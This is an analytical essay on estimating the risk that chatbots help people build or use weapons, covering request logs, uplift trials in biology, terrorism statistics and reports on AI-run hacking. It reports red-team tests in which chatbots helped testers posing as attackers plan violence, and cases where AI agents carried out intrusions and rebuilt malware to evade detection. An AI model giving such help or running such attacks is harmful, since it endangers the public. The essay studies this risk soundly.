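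Refusals alone probably don't deter many people who want help with ordinary violence, because chatbots often answer. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as would-be attackers on ten popular chatbots, and eight of the chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to Security Management. Refusals are more likely to deter people asking about biology, where companies have built their strictest safeguards. Fear of a ban or a police visit could deter people asking about either subject.

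Companies could learn something about deterrence by tracking how requests change when public knowledge changes. If open requests about poison fell sharply at several large providers in the weeks after the *Wall Street Journal*'s article of July 2026, publicity would be a more likely explanation than a sudden loss of interest.

A provider with weak safeguards and little reputation for monitoring would have the best record of what people ask when they feel safe. Such providers have little reason to search their logs for weapons requests and even less reason to publish the results.

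### Curious users, testers and fiction writers

Some alarming requests in a log come from people who want to see what the chatbot will do. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. About a quarter had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had first refused, often out of curiosity or for fun. The survey had no question specifically about weapons, and people elsewhere may behave differently. But if the same share applied to ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, that would be 175 million people. If one in 100,000 of them tested it with a weapons request, there would be 1,750 such users a year, more than the hundreds the *Journal* reported.

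Organisations also run their own tests of chatbots. *Eight in 10 popular AI chatbots would help teenagers plan violent attacks* (Desmarais, 2026) describes researchers who pretended to be 13-year-old boys planning mass violence. Tech Against Terrorism sent almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, or about 90 each. In November 2026, a US government watchdog reported that it had obtained information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots (IBTimes UK, *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, 2026). Such a team might send hundreds of alarming messages from a few accounts.

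If a company could remove all these people from its count, the number of real attackers would be lower than the headline figure, which supports the reassuring view. But it is hard to remove them without also losing real cases. A filter that excluded fiction would remove many people who write violent stories with a chatbot's help, but it would also have removed the conversations in which the Tumbler Ridge attacker wrote stories.

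Curious users also show whether a detector is working. If 500 of them ask openly in a year, and the company has a 30% chance of noticing each one, the chance that it notices none is practically zero. A large company that reports no alarming weapons requests probably has a failing detector, or counts only cases where it has established intent. Its s is then much lower than you would infer from the size of its log.

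## From the number of requests to the size of the risk

Even if a company solved every problem described so far and knew exactly how many people had asked its chatbot for help with a mass-casualty weapon, it could not work out the danger from that number alone. A bored student and a team of microbiologists might each count as one case, but the danger depends on how likely each is to succeed, how much the chatbot helps them and how many people they could harm.

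### A thousand novices and one trained group

Analysts usually combine these factors as expected harm. For each kind of actor, they multiply the number of actors (n) by the chance that each carries out an attack (p) and the average number of people harmed if one does (h), then add the results:

expected harm = n₁ × p₁ × h₁ + n₂ × p₂ × h₂ + …

In the invented example below, 1,000 curious novices and one trained group are interested in a weapon.

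| | Number | Chance that each succeeds | Expected attacks | Cases in a perfect count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious novices | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| Trained group | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1 |

The trained group adds a hundred times as many expected attacks as all the novices combined. If 900 of the novices lost interest, the company could report that weapons requests had fallen by 90%, but expected attacks would have fallen by less than 1%.

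The gap grows if the group could also do more damage. Suppose a successful novice would harm five people and the group, if it succeeded, would harm 10,000. The expected number of victims is then 0.0005 for the novices and 100 for the group.

These figures give the total risk. A chatbot is responsible only for the difference between the chance of success with it and the chance without it. If the trained group would have had a 0.8% chance anyway, the chatbot adds 0.2 percentage points, or 0.002 expected attacks. If the chatbot tripled each novice's chance, it would add about 0.00007 expected attacks across all 1,000 novices. The chatbot would therefore add about 30 times as much risk through the trained group, even though it raised that group's chance by only a quarter.

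This result depends on the invented chances. If the trained group's chance were one in 100,000, the novices would account for ten times as many expected attacks as the group, and counting novices would be a fairly good way to track the risk. Chatbot logs contain almost no information about how much more dangerous trained people are or how much a model helps them, so evidence on both has to come from experiments and history.

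### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers measure uplift by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how they do. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 trial in which eight people worked through basic laboratory protocols. The trial found no evidence that Claude helped, but all the participants did surprisingly well. Anthropic took their performance as a sign that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested, and helped sponsor a larger trial.

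For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. 77 of them, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Together, the tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals but no instructions.

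Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The team had designed the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

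Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. It suggests that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 85% chance that the true effect is positive.

The AI group also made somewhat better progress along the way. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step, and its members succeeded at growing human cells about six days sooner on average. But the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

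This is reassuring about the people most likely to appear in a chatbot log. The best available evidence suggests that a model from mid-2025 would have given modest practical help to an untrained person who asked openly about a pathogen. An average improvement of more than 2.6 times per task looks unlikely for such people.

However, five novices completed the core tasks without AI. The trial simplified some of the tasks and supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. An untrained person at home would have to find all of these without attracting attention, which may be much harder than the tasks themselves. The trial did not test whether AI helps with that, or with joining the separate steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

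AI helps novices much more with tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure seems to be an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI, so estimates of uplift can go out of date within two years.

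### People who already have training

Experts may gain more from a chatbot than novices do, even though they already know more of the material, because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. The novices in the laboratory trial struggled with both. OpenAI's early test of GPT-4 gave weak evidence for this. With access to the model, experts with doctorates scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

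Newer models seem to help more. In Anthropic's 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates who used the model averaged 0.64 on a planning task, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

Anthropic's published judgements have also changed. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, could not yet help well-resourced groups to produce new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. It rated the risk from such weapons as low but with "substantial uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) stated that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its CB-2 threshold, at which a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise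 needed for a new weapon.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1. In an outside review in September 2026, MCNAIR pointed out that this conclusion rests mostly on exercises in which testers found the model's strategic judgement, ideas and reliability of technical advice inadequate. Such exercises are probably the best way to test judgement, but they are slow, and the results depend on how well the testers use the model.

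Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of uplift for trained biologists, or for novices using 2026 models. The largest trial covers novices, who matter least in the invented example, using models that companies have since replaced. Such trials are hard to run because trained biologists are expensive to recruit for two months and no ethics board would let a team attempt a real weapon. A log with one request from a trained group is much harder to interpret than a log with a thousand from novices, because we have some idea of how little the novices gained.

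### Large attacks and short records

The number of people harmed is the hardest factor to estimate because a few very large attacks can account for much of the total. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) studied 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007 to find out whether an event as large as the attacks of 11 September 2001 was an outlier or was foreseeable from the smaller attacks. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest event in their data.

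One of their models is a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least x people falls by the same proportion each time x is multiplied by ten. For attacks that killed at least ten people, the estimated formula is

P(at least x deaths) = (x / 10)^(−1.4)

It gives each of these attacks about a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing at least 2,749 people, the number they used for New York on 11 September. The data contain 994 attacks that killed ten or more, so the chance that at least one would reach that size is

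1 − e^(−994/2,600) ≈ 32%

Clauset and Woodard repeated the estimate with other models that fitted the data about as well and with different ways of handling the uncertainty. Their results ranged from 11% to 35%, and they concluded that the attack was not an outlier or even particularly unlikely.

Under the power law, about 4% of the attacks that kill at least ten people kill 100 or more, but that 4% causes about 40% of the expected deaths. At the rate in the data, an attack on the scale of 11 September would happen about once a century. A typical ten-year record would therefore contain none, and would make terrorism look less deadly than it is on average.

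The pattern is even more extreme for international attacks, in which the attackers and targets come from different countries. Their corresponding power is about −0.93 instead of −1.4. Attacks that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people are then about 12% as common as those that kill between 100 and 1,000, but they cause about 17% more deaths in total. The same holds for each further tenfold step, so the formula gives an infinite average death toll. Real attacks must have some maximum death toll, since the world's population is finite, but the average depends heavily on what that maximum is.

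A contagious pathogen could have a similar effect on the estimated risk from biological weapons. Suppose a country has one poisoning a year that kills ten people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an engineered epidemic that kills a million. Expected deaths are ten a year from poisonings and 100 a year from epidemics. There is a 99.8% chance that a 20-year record would contain no epidemic, even though epidemics account for 91% of the expected deaths.

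Anthropic said it put strict biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, despite the inconvenience to legitimate scientists, because misuse could be catastrophic. It did not claim to have seen much misuse.

Clauset and Woodard's results also give some support to judging risk from counts. Their models gave a 4% to 12% chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September over a decade if there were about 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, and a 19% to 46% chance if there were about 2,000. The chance rises with the count because the models treat every attack as a draw from the same distribution, so each additional attack is another chance for a huge one. Chatbot requests are different if the people who ask openly are mostly novices and the most capable attackers go elsewhere. In that case, more requests from novices do not add chances of a catastrophe on the scale that a trained group could cause.

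Other statisticians doubted some of the assumptions. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reported questions about how best to model rare and extreme events and whether terrorist attacks are independent of each other. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) describes a problem with predicting rare events from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard assumed that the processes behind terrorism stay roughly the same, but wrote that it would be foolish to expect this to hold over very long periods. The assumption could obviously fail if a new technology helped attackers.

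### How conclusions about hacking changed

Cyber misuse is the best example of how quickly logs can become outdated, because companies have spent more than two years publishing what they found about hackers in their logs.

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hacking groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. The companies had not seen any particularly new kinds of attack, and OpenAI thought that GPT-4 offered hackers only limited help beyond existing tools. In January 2025, Google concluded that hackers were working faster with its Gemini models but had not gained new abilities.

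About eight months later, Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had Claude carry out attacks largely autonomously, rather than just answer questions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) called the operation a "fundamental shift".

By September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every type of hacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the operations it described, AI systems carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In the Russian espionage case, AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it. A criminal group used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud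 systems in about three hours.

The companies' reassuring statements in 2024 and early 2025 may well have described their logs accurately, but anyone who treated them as a forecast would have been badly wrong within two years. The number of hackers didn't need to grow, because the same people could do more with better models.

Some of the change probably comes from how companies report. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each saw different users, and Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that high-risk hackers now differ from low-risk ones mainly in how they coordinate AI systems, and no longer in their technical skill. The total of 832 bans doesn't show how many of those accounts were high-risk.

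Biology may change more slowly than hacking. A hacker can find out within seconds whether an attack worked and try again, whereas someone growing a virus may wait days for a result and needs physical materials. But the same reasoning applies to old records of biology requests. Suppose 20 trained people ask a chatbot for help with a weapon every year. If an early model adds 0.01 percentage points to each person's chance of success, and a later one adds a full percentage point, the chatbot's contribution rises from 0.002 expected attacks a year to 0.2, even though the number of people asking hasn't changed.

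Anthropic judged its 2025 models too weak to help skilled users with dangerous biology, but says it can't give the same assurance about its current ones. A log from 2025 therefore mostly records people asking for help that the model couldn't give. Only one misuse case in the September 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos models, and it concerned covertly copying a model's abilities. This is a good result, but Fable 5 had been out for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and its safeguards were unusually strict.

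### The sceptics' case

People who think catastrophic misuse is unlikely have much better evidence than chatbot logs, starting with how few serious biological attacks by terrorists are on record. In 1984, followers of the religious leader Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, which made about 750 people ill and killed nobody. In 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory.

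The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is probably the most important example. It had a lot of money, members with scientific training and a serious wish to kill large numbers of people, but its attempts to use botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s failed without any confirmed deaths. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. If a group like that could not make a working biological weapon over several years, a lone user with a chatbot seems unlikely to.

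Clauset and Woodard estimate that the chance of a chemical or biological attack on the scale of 11 September between 1968 and 2007 was 2.3%, compared with 37% for explosives. The chemical and biological estimate is lower because such attacks were rare at every size, even though they can be very large.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who predict extreme biological catastrophe rely on thin evidence and overlook the practical difficulties. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. A model that repeats what is in a library adds very little risk, however alarming its answers look. In 2024 they found that existing research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against misuse belong mainly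 outside the model, because whether an answer is harmful depends on what someone does with it.

A sceptic could combine these figures. A 2.3% chance over 40 years is about 0.058% a year. If AI made such attacks 1.4 times as likely, the factor Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, it would add about 0.024 percentage points a year, or about one extra attack every 4,100 years. This calculation is crude because it applies an estimate about novices doing single tasks to whole attacks by anyone, but it is at least as well founded as the invented chances used earlier.

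None of these figures come from a chatbot log, so the argument from scarce requests borrows most of its force from the historical record.

### Replies to the sceptics

The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. Clauset and Woodard's 90% interval for chemical and biological attacks runs from 0% to 8.5%, and the upper limit of Hong's estimate is 2.62. Using both upper limits gives one extra attack about every 280 years. That rate is nearly 15 times the sceptic's figure, though it is deliberately pessimistic because it combines two worst cases. It also still uses uplift for novices, because there is no equivalent laboratory estimate for trained people.

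The number of deaths matters even more. If the extra attack every 4,100 years killed 10,000 people, AI would cause about 2.4 expected deaths a year, and there would be more urgent problems to work on. If the attack started an epidemic that killed a million, AI would cause about 240. Anthropic calls AI-assisted biological attacks low in probability and high in impact, and says its staff disagree about how large the risk is and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

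The historical record also comes almost entirely from a time when attackers had no AI and worse biotechnology, so it can't show how a group like Aum Shinrikyo would do today. Anthropic argues that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard laboratory kits and easily available equipment have weakened obstacles that used to protect us. Aum's scientists may have failed because they lacked know-how that a model can now supply, in which case their failure is less reassuring. But a chatbot might not have helped much if the group failed because it was badly run and impatient. The four attack-free years since chatbots became public are too few to show how much AI has changed the risk.

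Most of the novices in the laboratory trial failed even with a full laboratory, which supports the sceptics. But more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. So at least some of the hands-on skill that is supposed to protect us is easier to learn than specialists thought.

Marginal risk is the right thing to measure when deciding whether to release a model, but the result depends on what the model is compared with. A company can compare its model with a library, or with the other chatbots that people could use instead. The second comparison has the weakness already described for open-weight releases, since small additions by many companies can add up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* therefore estimates both the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems and the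 risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

A sceptic can accept most of this and still reasonably think the risk is small until there is better evidence, because showing that something could have changed does not show that it has. The most useful study would probably repeat the laboratory trial with trained biologists and current models. If the biologists did no better with AI than without it, people worried about misuse should worry less, and if they did much better, sceptics would need to revise their estimate of marginal risk.
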